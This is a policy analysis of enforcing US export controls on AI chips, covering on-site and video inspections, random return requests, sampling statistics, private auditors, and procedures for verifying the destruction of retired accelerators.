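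If the allegations are right, the inspectors' usual test, checking serial numbers, was nearly worthless against this scheme. A serial number is hard to invent because it has to match a record, but a smuggler who has the real server also has its real label, and can use a household appliance to move that label to an empty case. An inspector then finds the number on the list while the server runs in China. Checking more labels doesn't help, because they are all genuine.

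Reviews of paperwork did no better. In 2024 a Super Micro board member led an internal investigation that included 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of diversion or had tried to get around export controls. Gerut notes that court records indicate the alleged scheme was already under way by then.

### What an inspector should do in the room

Based on the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company name its representatives before the visit and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival. They also recommend that inspectors check labels for signs of tampering and physically test whether the equipment works. For stronger evidence, inspectors can first screen chips by serial number, then request cryptographic attestation from a chip that is switched on.

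A replica has no secret key, so it can't pass this test. But if the server is connected to an outside network, a real chip in another country could supply the signature. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server before sending the challenge over a direct cable.

Testing servers is harder in a warehouse, where they are in boxes and the building may not have enough power or cooling to run them. But an inspector who suspects that the entire stock is fake needs to test only one or two machines and could have them taken to a place with suitable power. The inspector, not the host, must choose which boxes to open.

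Even a thorough inspection shows only that the chips were there that day. A holder with several sites could move the same chips from one to the next ahead of scheduled visits. Unannounced visits make this riskier, as do visits to several sites on the same day.

The larger problem is that BIS has too few inspectors. It conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which officials verify a foreign buyer or the goods it received, and these have to cover every kind of controlled export. According to Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, one export control officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips. An older CSIS analysis, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, found that BIS analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies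 than its staff could visit. It asked for 48 more enforcement positions at $18.4 million a year. The administration has since requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that this would not fully end the shortage.

BIS has also had trouble managing the checks it does make. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain inspections of goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong, according to Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general. The May 2026 audit made six recommendations on end-use checks, and BIS agreed with four (Commerce OIG, 2026).

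### Inspecting by video

Video lets auditors check the chips without travelling to the data centre. Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Alternatively, a data centre employee can carry a camera around while the auditor gives directions.

The auditor must first establish that the video is real. Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald want the auditor to control the encrypted connection and make unpredictable requests. The employee might have to hold up a code, open a particular rack or show a randomly chosen serial number. For fixed cameras, they suggest a cryptographic certificate in each device to prove which camera took the footage, and overlapping fields of view so that anyone who tampers with one camera appears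 on another. Laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors already use to detect movement around guarded items, would force a cheat to deceive several systems at once.

These precautions can show that the video is live, but they are much less useful for showing that the servers work. A good replica looks as convincing on live video as in a photograph, and a remote auditor cannot pick it up or feel whether it is warm. The employee can show the auditor a system dashboard, but the holder controls the dashboard too. Location data in the video can help, though a camera that relies on ordinary satellite positioning is vulnerable to the same false signals as a chip. An auditor could add attestation to the video inspection, but much of the evidence would then come from the chip's signature.

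An auditor who checks only the racks on a company's list could miss chips in a warehouse the company hasn't disclosed. The IAEA made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when it concentrated on checking facilities that governments had declared and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country.

### Asking for the chip itself

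A random return request makes the holder bring the evidence to the inspector. The idea appeared in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), and Avellar and Grunewald have since worked it out in more detail:

1. BIS sets up the chip registry.
2. BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers from it at random.
3. The owner of each drawn chip has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office, using an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS.
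4. Staff there check the chip's identity against export and inventory records.
5. BIS returns the chip to its owner.

The deadline is short so that meeting it is good evidence that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. It isn't proof, because Shenzhen is only a few hours from Singapore by air and a smuggler could in principle fetch a chip back in time. The smuggler would have to find the right chip among perhaps thousands, persuade the buyer to shut down a server and hand over the chip, and get it past customs. They would also have to be ready to do this for any serial number on any day. A front company working closely with one Chinese customer might manage it a few times, but a broker who sold to strangers probably couldn't. BIS could make it harder still by requiring the courier to collect the chip from its registered address.

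Auditors need to check more than the label to identify a chip. Suppose a company has smuggled out 990 of its 1,000 H100s and kept ten. If embassy staff look only at labels, the company can put the requested serial number on one of the ten and pass every time. Avellar and Grunewald say staff should be trained to recognise swapped serial numbers and replicas. Attestation would be more reliable than visual inspection, but each post would need a server to run the chip in.

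The owner would lose some computing time to the requests. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so removing one is routine, and BIS could lend a substitute from a reserve stock. The government would mainly pay for secure storage, intake procedures and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. No export-control agency uses the method yet.

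### How many chips are enough?

An inspector doesn't need to see every chip to notice that many have gone. If a share *p* of a fleet is missing and the inspector draws *n* chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that 59 checks in a row all find the chip present is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 checks have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. For small losses, dividing 3 by the missing share gives roughly the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection.

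| Share missing | Draws needed for a 95% chance | Chips missing from a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

The sample needed to detect a given share of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so sampling is very efficient for large holders. Megaspeed's reported imports and Nvidia's count differed by about 50,000 GPUs. If all of those GPUs were missing, requests to see seven randomly chosen chips would have had a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the GPUs were in storage, Megaspeed could have produced them.

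The same table applies to a clean result. An inspector who draws 59 chips from a fleet of 100,000 and receives them all can be fairly confident that fewer than 5,000 are missing. At the 2024 server price, 5,000 H100s would be worth nearly $190 million, so stealing chips could still be profitable even at a scale the audit might miss.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises a missing chip when it is sampled. If a replica or a swapped label deceives the inspector nine times out of ten, a 5% loss is only as easy to detect as a 0.5% loss, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 598. If the deception always works, no sample is large enough. Running a few chips is therefore a much better check than reading many labels.

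Honest holders will also fail some requests. Suppose 0.5% of the registry's entries are wrong because someone scrapped a chip and forgot to report it. A sample of 59 would then have a 26% chance of including at least one of these entries, and a sample of 299 would have a 78% chance. Avellar and Grunewald sensibly treat a missed request as a reason to investigate or send an inspector. The penalty, if any, is a separate question.

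Small holders are much harder to check this way. If BIS drew 299 chips from a worldwide registry of a million, a shell company with 200 of them would have about a 6% chance of receiving a request. Testing every holder separately would solve this, but 59 draws from each of 1,000 companies would mean 59,000 parcels, so BIS would have to choose which companies to test.

### Hiring private inspectors

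Aarne and Grunewald propose a market for private inspectors to make up for the shortage of government ones. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an export auditor, who would write an audit plan, get BIS to approve it, carry out random site visits and report any evidence of a violation. BIS does not yet accredit auditors, but candidates include the large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist businesses. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or create an exception so that buyers who hire an auditor don't need a licence.

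Two researchers estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% probability of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and 6 to 14 people to run it, though the researchers call these staffing figures highly uncertain.

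Seventy visits a month is 840 a year, more than half the number of end-use checks BIS now makes worldwide. Each visit would cost about $3,000. That looks low for a team that has to travel, open servers and run tests, although Aarne and Grunewald regard their estimate as an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. Even at ten times that price, the programme would cost 0.05% of the chips' value, so the budget is not a serious objection.

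The 95% is harder to interpret. It depends on inspectors visiting sites with more chips more often, most simply in proportion to the number of chips. Over six months there would be 420 visits per million chips, so a site with *s* chips could expect 420 × *s* / 1,000,000 visits. If visits come at random times, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of visits and *e* is about 2.718.

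A site with about 7,100 chips would then receive an average of three visits in six months, with a 95% chance of at least one. A site with 500 chips would average 0.21 visits, with a 19% chance of at least one. Over two years, that chance would rise to only 57%.

This doesn't contradict the estimate, which concerns a random chip, and most chips may be at large sites. But the average can hide a great deal. Imagine a million chips spread over 45 sites of 20,000 and 200 sites of 500. Inspectors could keep the same 420 visits and still go to larger sites more often, but make the difference less steep:

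| Chance of a visit within six months | Each large site | Each small site | Average over all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits proportional to size (8.4 per large site, 0.21 per small site) | Over 99.9% | 19% | 92% |
| Less steep (4.7 per large site, about 1 per small site) | 99% | 65% | 96% |

The proportional plan wastes visits on large sites that inspectors have almost certainly seen already. The less steep plan fits the condition Aarne and Grunewald set and reaches their 95% in this example, but about a third of the small sites would still go six months without a visit. Smugglers don't pick chips at random. One of the two main routes CNAS modelled runs through shell companies that buy small lots, and a smuggler who knew the inspection rule would keep each site small.

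To give each of the 245 sites a 95% chance of a visit, inspectors would need about 735 visits every six months instead of 420. This would raise the annual cost from $2.5 million to about $4.4 million, which is still affordable. Visiting each site exactly once every six months would take only 245 visits and cost less, but after each visit the owner would know that nobody was coming back until the next six-month period. A sensible plan might guarantee each site one visit and make the rest a surprise.

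All these figures hold only if a visit always detects a diversion. If each visit had only a 50% chance of detecting one, the 95% chance of detection at the site with 7,100 chips would fall to 78%. Visits like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, with dummies on display and the auditor elsewhere, would detect almost no diversions.

Auditors could also use what they know about each buyer to decide whom to visit. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) argues that a few bad actors probably account for most diversion, and that easy, scripted audits spread evenly over all distributors would therefore hardly affect it. The essay assumes this concentration rather than measuring it, but two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's tally. For chips, targeting audits by risk would mean more visits to new companies, buyers without a plausible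 data centre and customers whose orders suddenly grow. Some visits should stay random, because a well-prepared front company looks like a low-risk customer.

### Who pays the auditor

An importer that hires its own auditor would usually prefer a clean report, and the auditor would want to keep the client. Aarne and Grunewald expect competition to make inspections cheaper and better, but it could also reward the least thorough auditors. Their safeguards are accreditation, BIS approval of the audit plan, and penalties for auditors that don't carry it out. These would probably deter auditors from skipping visits, but they would do less to stop an auditor from making every visit and checking only the labels.

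*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, financial reports and medical software, to work out who should audit advanced AI models. It divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body oversees them. Public bodies tend to do more where verification is costly, information is sensitive, and the possible harm to outsiders is large or uncertain. The study doesn't measure which regimes work best.

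Counting and testing servers is routine work that private firms can do cheaply, but a false report could harm national security. It would therefore make sense for BIS to draw the sample and judge doubtful results, and for private inspectors to collect the evidence. Stein and colleagues describe a pool of auditors from which a public body appoints one for each job. If chip audits worked this way, the importer could still pay, but an auditor could not win more of its business by being lenient. The Super Micro allegations suggest that BIS should also appoint the auditor late and keep the name from the importer until the inspector arrives, so that the importer has less time to arrange entertainment for the inspector.

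BIS could check the auditors by sampling too. Repeating 5% of the inspections itself would take 42 visits a year for every million chips, which even its present staff could probably manage. If one firm did all the audits and wrongly approved one in ten of the sites it inspected, the 42 repeat visits would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those sites. If six firms shared the work equally, each would face only seven repeat visits a year, and the chance of catching any one firm with the same error rate would fall to 52%. BIS would have to go back quickly, before the owner could bring in replacement chips.

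## How can anyone be sure that a retired chip is destroyed?

A smuggler can report a chip as scrapped with one false entry, which is easier than faking its location for as long as anyone checks. Once the registry lists a chip as destroyed, inspectors stop looking for it in the racks, nobody investigates why it has stopped responding on the network, and auditors no longer include its serial number in random return requests. More sampling doesn't help, because auditors draw their samples from the chips still on the list. A company that sold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips and reported them as scrapped could produce all the remaining 9,000.

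Falsely reporting a chip as destroyed can also be profitable, because a chip that is obsolete for one customer may be useful to another. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* argues that older GPUs move on to less demanding work that still earns money. An H100 cost about $37,500 at the 2024 server price, and even a used one is worth far more than scrap metal. A deposit would increase the incentive to lie, since a convincing false report would earn the holder a refund as well as the sale price.

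Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call for "verified decommissioning" of any AI chip that its holder declares inoperable or obsolete, so that nobody can quietly resell it. They compare this to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, but give it only one sentence and don't specify a procedure. They class the task as a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one with unclear requirements, and adding location checks to a chip's firmware as a "tame" technical one. That seems right, because proof of destruction depends mostly on who witnessed it and who paid the witnesses, whereas a location check based on signal timing relies on the speed of light.

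*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, but for a different reason. It concerns chips with added security hardware that would enforce agreed rules. Without this step, an owner could report a device as failed and then tamper with it in private. A false report would also hide an attempt to extract a chip's attestation key, because nobody would ask why the chip had stopped responding.

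### Which kinds of retirement are final?

A chip can leave service in several ways, and most of them are reversible.

| What happens to the chip | Can it run again? | What the registry should show |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Yes, once someone plugs it in | Open, with the storage address |
| Disabling by software | Usually, if someone restores the software or gets around the lock | Open, marked as disabled |
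| Return to the manufacturer | Often, after repair | Open, with the manufacturer as holder |
| Resale | Yes | Open, with the buyer as holder |
| Recovery of parts | The processor and memory may run on another board | Open until someone accounts for both |
| Destruction of processor and memory | No | Closed |

Returning a chip to an authorised party completes decommissioning for the holder, who could then get a deposit back. But a manufacturer may refurbish the chip and send it to another customer, so the registry should keep tracking it.

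Large-scale destruction of working chips would be unusual. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, describes an international chip register that would record chips their owners report as destroyed, damaged beyond use, lost or stolen, and might investigate large numbers of such reports. The proposal predicts few of them, because owners take care of expensive hardware and usually sell old chips when they upgrade. It makes an exception for very security-conscious customers, such as intelligence agencies. A commercial data centre operator that claims to have shredded a whole generation of working accelerators should therefore expect questions, unless its licence required this.

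### Repairs and salvaged parts

A broken chip can sometimes be repaired and used again. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters in July 2025 that about a dozen companies in China specialised in repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s, the previous generation. One of the two said it repaired up to 500 a month. A holder could therefore truthfully report that a chip had failed and then sell it for repair, and the registry would still list it as failed after it was running again.

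Salvage is harder to detect because a chip's working parts can be separated from its serial number. An H100's processor die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) shares a sealed package with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the manufacturer solders this package to a circuit board. The serial number is on the board, while the attestation key is inside the die. Someone could move the package, including the key, to another board and then shred the old board on camera. The video would show the correct serial number even though the processor and memory had been kept.

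Reusing parts from a retired accelerator takes skill and equipment, but Chinese workshops have done something similar with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, by moving its processor and memory to new boards that fit better in servers. Separating an H100's memory from its package would be much harder, but someone might still try because the United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. A destruction rule should therefore name both the die and the memory, because people might destroy only the cheap parts if the rule just says "the GPU" or "the board".

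### A procedure for destroying chips

Existing proposals mostly stop at the principle that someone should verify the destruction. A workable procedure could combine parts of several of them:

1. **Notice.** The holder tells the registry which chip it wants to retire, why, and where the chip is. The entry changes to "retirement pending", and the chip remains subject to inspections and return requests.
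2. **Identity check.** While the chip still works, an inspector disconnects its server from outside networks and asks it to sign a challenge. The inspector compares the signature, the label and the board's serial number with the registry.
3. **Sealed custody.** The inspector puts the chip in a container with a numbered seal that shows if anyone opens it. Both sides sign at every handover.
4. **Witnessed destruction.** At the destruction firm, a witness whom the holder did not choose checks the seal, opens the container and watches the die and memory go into the shredder.
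5. **Closure.** The firm and the witness report separately to the registry, which closes the entry only if their reports match. The holder can't close it.
6. **Later checks.** Inspectors visit the destruction firm without warning and test whether it does what it reports.

The third step borrows from chain-of-custody proposals, which record who is responsible for a chip at any time. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest holder on record is responsible if a chip goes missing, so a data centre would want a signed receipt from the courier, and the courier would want one from the destruction firm. *OHGOOD* requires the buyer to confirm any transfer, because a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips that it still had. The destruction firm should confirm receipt for the same reason.

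Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware used for governance should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because making it completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. A cheap seal on a box of retired chips can meet that standard. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests filming chips in storage and in transit to detect tampering, and the same cameras could film the trip to the shredder.

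A simpler way to guard against swaps in transit is to repeat the identity check at the destruction firm. If a chip still works, the firm can plug it into a test server and request another signature minutes before shredding it. This would detect a swap unless the smuggler had extracted the original chip's key. The firm would need a test server for each type of chip, which is affordable for a business that handles thousands of chips.

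A coarse shredder that leaves pieces several centimetres long might leave a memory stack intact, because the stacks in an H100 are about a centimetre across. The witness should either watch the package being cut through the die and every stack or check that the remaining pieces are no more than a few millimetres wide.

### Checking the destruction firm

A dishonest destruction firm is more dangerous than a dishonest data centre because it handles chips from many holders and can get all those chips removed from the registry without destroying them. Inspectors can't audit its past work by counting chips, since a bag of fragments has no serial numbers. Weighing the bag shows only that the firm shredded something, which could have been empty boards.

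Inspectors need to see the chips before the firm destroys them. The firm could hold each sealed batch for a few days, during which an inspector might arrive, pick chips by serial number, test them and watch the shredding. As with checks in a data centre, 59 random picks would probably be enough to expose a firm that had diverted one chip in 20. The firm must not know which batches the inspector will open, or it could divert chips from the others.

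A closed entry can also expose fraud later. If a chip certified as destroyed answers a landmark server, appears in a repair shop or turns up in a customs seizure, the registry shows which firm and witness signed for its destruction. Inspectors can then recheck everything else that the firm and witness signed. This only works if the landmark operators keep the certificates of destroyed chips on file and raise an alarm when one of those chips responds.

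*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that chain-of-custody systems without routine and credible verification "risk becoming symbolic rather than operational". The danger is greatest at destruction, the last step in the chain, because there is no next recipient to report a missing chip.

Witnessing the destruction of chips that fail in routine use would not be expensive. A company with 10,000 chips might retire a few dozen broken ones a year, which it could keep sealed and destroy together in one or two sessions. Witnessing would take more work when the company replaces its whole fleet.

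### What certificates of destruction prove

Companies that dispose of computers already get certificates of destruction from recycling firms. A certificate is typically signed and lists the serial numbers, the method and the date. Its main purpose is to protect the customer's data. A hospital or a bank, for example, wants evidence that nobody can recover its files from an old drive.

The data-sanitisation guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reflect this purpose. They describe three methods, called clearing, purging and destroying. Clearing and purging remove data with different degrees of certainty and can leave the device fit for reuse. Destroying the device also makes it useless for storing data.

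An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the data in it needs very little treatment to protect. For this type of memory, the 2014 edition of the NIST guidelines accepted switching off the device and disconnecting it from its power source. A recycling firm could therefore correctly certify that it had purged an H100's memory, then sell the chip the next day. Many recyclers would consider that the best result, since industry standards such as R2 rank reuse above shredding for environmental reasons.

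Even a certificate that promises physical destruction is weaker evidence for export control than for data protection. A bank wants its drives destroyed and will suffer if the recycler cheats, so it has a reason to choose a careful one. A smuggler wants to get the certificate and keep the chip, so would look for a careless or corrupt recycler. The certificate also usually relies on the serial number on a label, which is no more trustworthy here than in the Super Micro case.

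The recycling industry is still useful here because it already has shredders, locked containers, cameras and systems for scanning serial numbers. But it lacks a test of the chip's identity, a witness whom the customer doesn't pay, and a registry that matches each chip's destruction to its original export.

### Chips that no longer switch on

The procedure works best for chips that still run but that the holder has replaced. A dead chip can't sign a challenge, and the fingerprinting method of Tee and Happel doesn't help either, because it measures how a running chip behaves.

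Some failed chips may still partly work. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study by Cui and colleagues of the supercomputer Delta at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, records why operators replaced six GPUs. Four A100s failed to boot, and two H100s had memory errors that they could no longer repair by switching to spare rows of memory. A chip with faulty memory is unfit for serious work but may still be able to sign a number. Holders should therefore try attestation before they unplug any failing chip, and the registry should record the attempt.

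If a chip really is dead, its holder should at least have to hand over the whole module, with the package still attached, instead of sending a photograph or a technician's report. An inspector can then read the label, check the board's part numbers and perhaps read the serial number from a small memory chip on the board, even if the processor doesn't run. These records identify the board but don't prove that the original package is still on it.

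Inspectors can open some of the packages to check what is inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes delayering a random sample of chips, which means removing their layers one by one to examine the circuits, to check that the hardware matches its published design. Delayering ruins a chip, but that hardly matters if the chip is about to be shredded. A much cruder examination would show whether a package contains a real H100 die or blank silicon.

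Watching an H100 being destroyed would not show inspectors which H100 it was. A manufacturer could record microscopic marks on each package or die before sale, and inspectors could look for the same marks years later. But this would require a reference image of every chip, and the marks would have to survive heat, cleaning and removal of the cooler. The method could identify only future chips, not the ones already abroad.

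Without that link, a smuggler can surrender somebody else's dead chip. Repair shops accumulate chips they can't fix, and one of these on a board with the right label could stand in for a working H100 that had gone to China. The number of real failures limits this trick. The 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates have been smuggled would produce about 2,100 dead ones a year at Delta's overall replacement rate, or 3,800 at the rate for its H100s. Smugglers could use each dead chip only once if the destruction firm shredded it. Those chips could still hide a substantial trade, so inspectors also need to know how many chips should fail in a fleet with no smuggling.

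### How many failures are too many?

The replacement rate of about 0.45% a year comes from Delta's six replacements. Operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. Together the GPUs were in operation for about 1,342 chip-years:

448 × 895/365 + 608 × 146/365 ≈ 1,342

Six replacements in 1,342 chip-years is a rate of 0.45% a year, so a fleet of 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements annually. If failures are independent, the yearly number would vary according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with a standard deviation of √45, or about 7. A holder who reported 100 failures in a year would be eight standard deviations above the average. A fleet with this failure rate would reach 100 about once in a trillion years, so the holder's report would warrant an inquiry.

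But that calculation treats 0.45% as exact, even though it is based on only six replacements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.97%, or 16 to 97 replacements a year in a fleet of 10,000. The rate also differed between GPU types, at 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, although the H100 figure is based on just two replacements.

The last column below gives the number of claims that an honest holder would reach in no more than one year in a hundred.

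| Assumed yearly rate | Basis | Expected failures in 10,000 chips | Claims that call for an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | Delta's A100s | 36 | 52 |
| 0.45% | All Delta GPUs | 45 | 62 |
| 0.82% | Delta's H100s | 82 | 105 |
| 0.97% | Upper end of the range for all Delta GPUs | 97 | 122 |
| 9% | Failures during Llama 3 training | 900 | About 970 |

At the H100 rate, 100 claims would not stand out much, because an honest holder would have about a 3% chance of reporting that many in a year. It would still be reasonable to ask for the dead chips and the error logs, but not to assume fraud.

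The 9% figure comes from *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, a legal blog post that derives it from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B language model. It shouldn't be used as the threshold, because a failure can interrupt training without permanently disabling the chip. Delta's logs contain more than 16,000 critical GPU errors but only six replacements. Operators can usually clear such errors by resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. If an inspector used 9% for a fleet whose true rate was 0.45%, the holder could sell more than 900 working chips a year, worth about $35 million new, and report them as failures.

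Delta's rate may be too low for a commercial fleet, though. Its GPUs were not especially busy, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, according to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). The count also leaves out the testing period before Delta opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent and technicians replaced some hardware. And the H100s were part of GH200 "superchips", which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor and may fail at a different rate from the standard version.

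The repair firm in Shenzhen also suggests a higher rate. It claims up to 500 repairs a month, or 6,000 a year, which is more than Delta's H100 rate predicts for all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. The firm also repairs chips that reached China legally, and some repairs may be minor, but it would be surprising if one shop handled so much of the country's demand.

Manufacturers could provide much better numbers on chip failures because they see which chips customers return under warranty, by model and age. BIS could ask for those records. About 100 replacements would be enough to estimate the replacement rate to within roughly a fifth. If the rate is 0.45% a year, that would take one year of records from some 22,000 chips. Inspectors could also use warranty claims to check individual holders, since a company whose H100 really fails under warranty normally wants a free replacement. If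 a company reports 100 failures to the registry but makes only 45 warranty claims, an inspector should ask about the other 55.

A yearly threshold still lets a holder cheat a little each year. With a true failure rate of 0.45% and a threshold of 62, a holder could report 61 failures every year, about 16 of them false. Inspectors can prevent most of this cheating by keeping a running total. After two years, the holder would have reported 122 failures, while an honest holder would have at most a 1% chance of reporting 114 or more.

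Small holders are harder to judge. A company with 100 chips should have a failure about once every two years, but about 1% of honest companies of that size would have three or more in a single year. If BIS watched 1,000 such companies, it would see about 11 of these cases a year even if none involved fraud. Failures can also come in groups, since one cooling fault or power surge may ruin a whole rack. A high count should therefore lead to a request for evidence before anyone imposes a penalty.

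When a company replaces a whole generation of working chips, its accounts may be more useful to inspectors than any failure rate. According to the same legal blog, many large operators spread the cost of their GPUs over five or six years, so a company that scrapped thousands after two years should show a large loss. If its accounts show income from selling equipment instead, the chips probably still exist. But accounts don't identify individual chips, so a holder that retires 10,000 working accelerators at once should have to put them all through the full procedure.

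## Where must leased or exported equipment already be returned, and what backs the duty?

Deposits on AI accelerators are still an idea, but governments have long required people to return or account for other equipment. Some of these arrangements use money as security, while others rely on penalties or the buyer's wish to keep buying.

| Arrangement | Who owes what | Deadline | Accepted proof | What backs the duty |
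|---|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary export exception | The exporter must bring the item back or get a licence | One year, or up to four if BIS agrees | The return rule specifies none | Penalties for breaking export rules |
| US temporary import bond | The importer must re-export or destroy the goods | One year, or up to three with extensions | Evidence of export or supervised destruction | A bond, usually for double the duty |
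| ATA carnet | The holder must take the goods out again | At most one year | Customs stamps on the carnet's vouchers | A guaranteeing association that pays if the holder doesn't |
| EU rules on strong radioactive sources | The holder must pass on a disused source safely | Without undue delay after last use | Records and notices to the regulator | Financial security, or an equivalent |
| Exported Stinger missiles | The buyer government must let US officials count them | Every year | Serial numbers | Access to future US weapons |

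### Temporary exports

American exporters can send some controlled goods abroad temporarily without a licence. Under BIS's temporary export exception, 15 CFR 740.9, the exporter must bring the goods back as soon as practicable and within a year. An exporter who wants more time must apply at least 90 days before the year is up, and BIS can allow up to four years from the original shipment. Selling the goods abroad requires the same licence as a direct sale from the United States.

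The exception doesn't cover goods that a customer has already ordered or that the exporter plans to lease or rent out abroad. An American company that wants to lease accelerators to a foreign data centre therefore needs a licence wherever a sale would need one. For trade shows, the exporter must keep ownership and "effective control" of the goods, and can normally show them at one site for no more than 120 days.

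Accelerators face tighter limits. Under the July 2026 text of *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the temporary exception allows AI chips and the servers that contain them to go to some countries only for inspection, testing, calibration or repair. These are countries that the United States lists for national security, missile or arms embargo reasons, apart from some partner countries. For example, Nvidia could not use the exception to exhibit an H100 in Shanghai. The same limit applies to companies with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. The text predates the November 2026 rule for Singapore and four other countries, so it may not reflect how the exception now works there.

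Under the repair clause, a data centre in Southeast Asia could apparently send a faulty H100 to a workshop in Shenzhen without a licence, as long as the chip comes back within a year and no separate rule on the user or end use forbids the shipment. Shenzhen's repair shops handle hundreds of these chips a month, so a customs officer would find it hard to tell a chip sent for repair from a smuggled one.

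Another exception, for one-for-one replacement parts, is closer to decommissioning. It requires the defective part to be destroyed abroad or promptly returned to the replacement's supplier. This exception can still be used for accelerators, so a duty to return or destroy some broken chips may already exist.

The temporary exception has no deposit, and its general return rule doesn't require exporters to send BIS proof that the goods came back. Only news organisations working in a few countries, such as Russia and North Korea, have to send a packing list and an expected return date, which BIS's enforcement office may check. Exporters also don't have to return items they consumed or destroyed in normal use. If an exporter said a chip had burned out during testing, BIS would face the same problem as when a holder claims to have shredded one.

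### Customs bonds and carnets

Customs authorities ask for security in advance. A company that brings goods into the United States temporarily, such as for a film shoot, can avoid import duty by posting a bond and promising to take them out again. eCFR's *§ 10.31 Entry; bond* usually sets the bond at double the duties and fees due on an ordinary import, or 110% of them for professional equipment and some samples. The importer can deposit cash instead of finding a surety. eCFR's *§ 113.62 Basic importation and entry bond conditions* allows a bond to cover a single transaction or a continuing series. A continuing bond would suit a data centre that receives chips every month.

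The importer must describe each article and list its value and any identifying numbers. Customs officers check the goods against this list when circumstances warrant it, and occasionally even when they don't. The importer can then clear the bond by proving that the goods left the country or that customs supervised their destruction.

An ATA carnet replaces the bond for people who take the same goods through several countries. It is a customs document issued by a national body, often a chamber of commerce. A guaranteeing association in each country promises to pay if the goods don't leave. Under a 2019 text of the US rule on LegalFix, the association has six months to prove that the goods left. If it can't, it must pay immediately, but it gets the money back if it finds the proof within the next three months.

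This is a fair way to treat honest holders who lose their paperwork, but it is slow. Customs can make a claim up to a year after a carnet expires. With a carnet valid for one year, the money might not be settled until 33 months after issue:

12 months' validity + 12 to make a claim + 6 to find proof + 3 for a refund = 33

The amounts would also be too small to deter chip smuggling. For a $300,000 server that would normally incur a 5% duty, the duty would be $15,000 and the bond $30,000, a tenth of the price. That bond would fully protect customs, which would lose only the duty if the server stayed in the country. But a smuggler who forfeited the bond would still profit from any resale above $330,000, before other costs. If the server were duty-free, the bond would cover little more than fees.

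Importers can also pay and keep the goods. A customs notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes how an importer could close the bond by waiving notice of a claim and paying the liquidated damages, the sum fixed in advance for a breach. This is sensible for a tax, because the government gets its money either way, but for an export control it would amount to selling permission to divert chips. Forfeiting a deposit must therefore not end the holder's duty to account for the chip.

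### Radioactive sources

A sealed radioactive source is a capsule of radioactive material that a hospital might use to treat cancer or a factory to inspect welds. The European Union's 2013 directive on radiation safety requires plans for the end of a strong source's life before anyone can get a licence to use it. The plans must be backed by financial security or an equivalent that remains available even if the holder becomes insolvent or closes.

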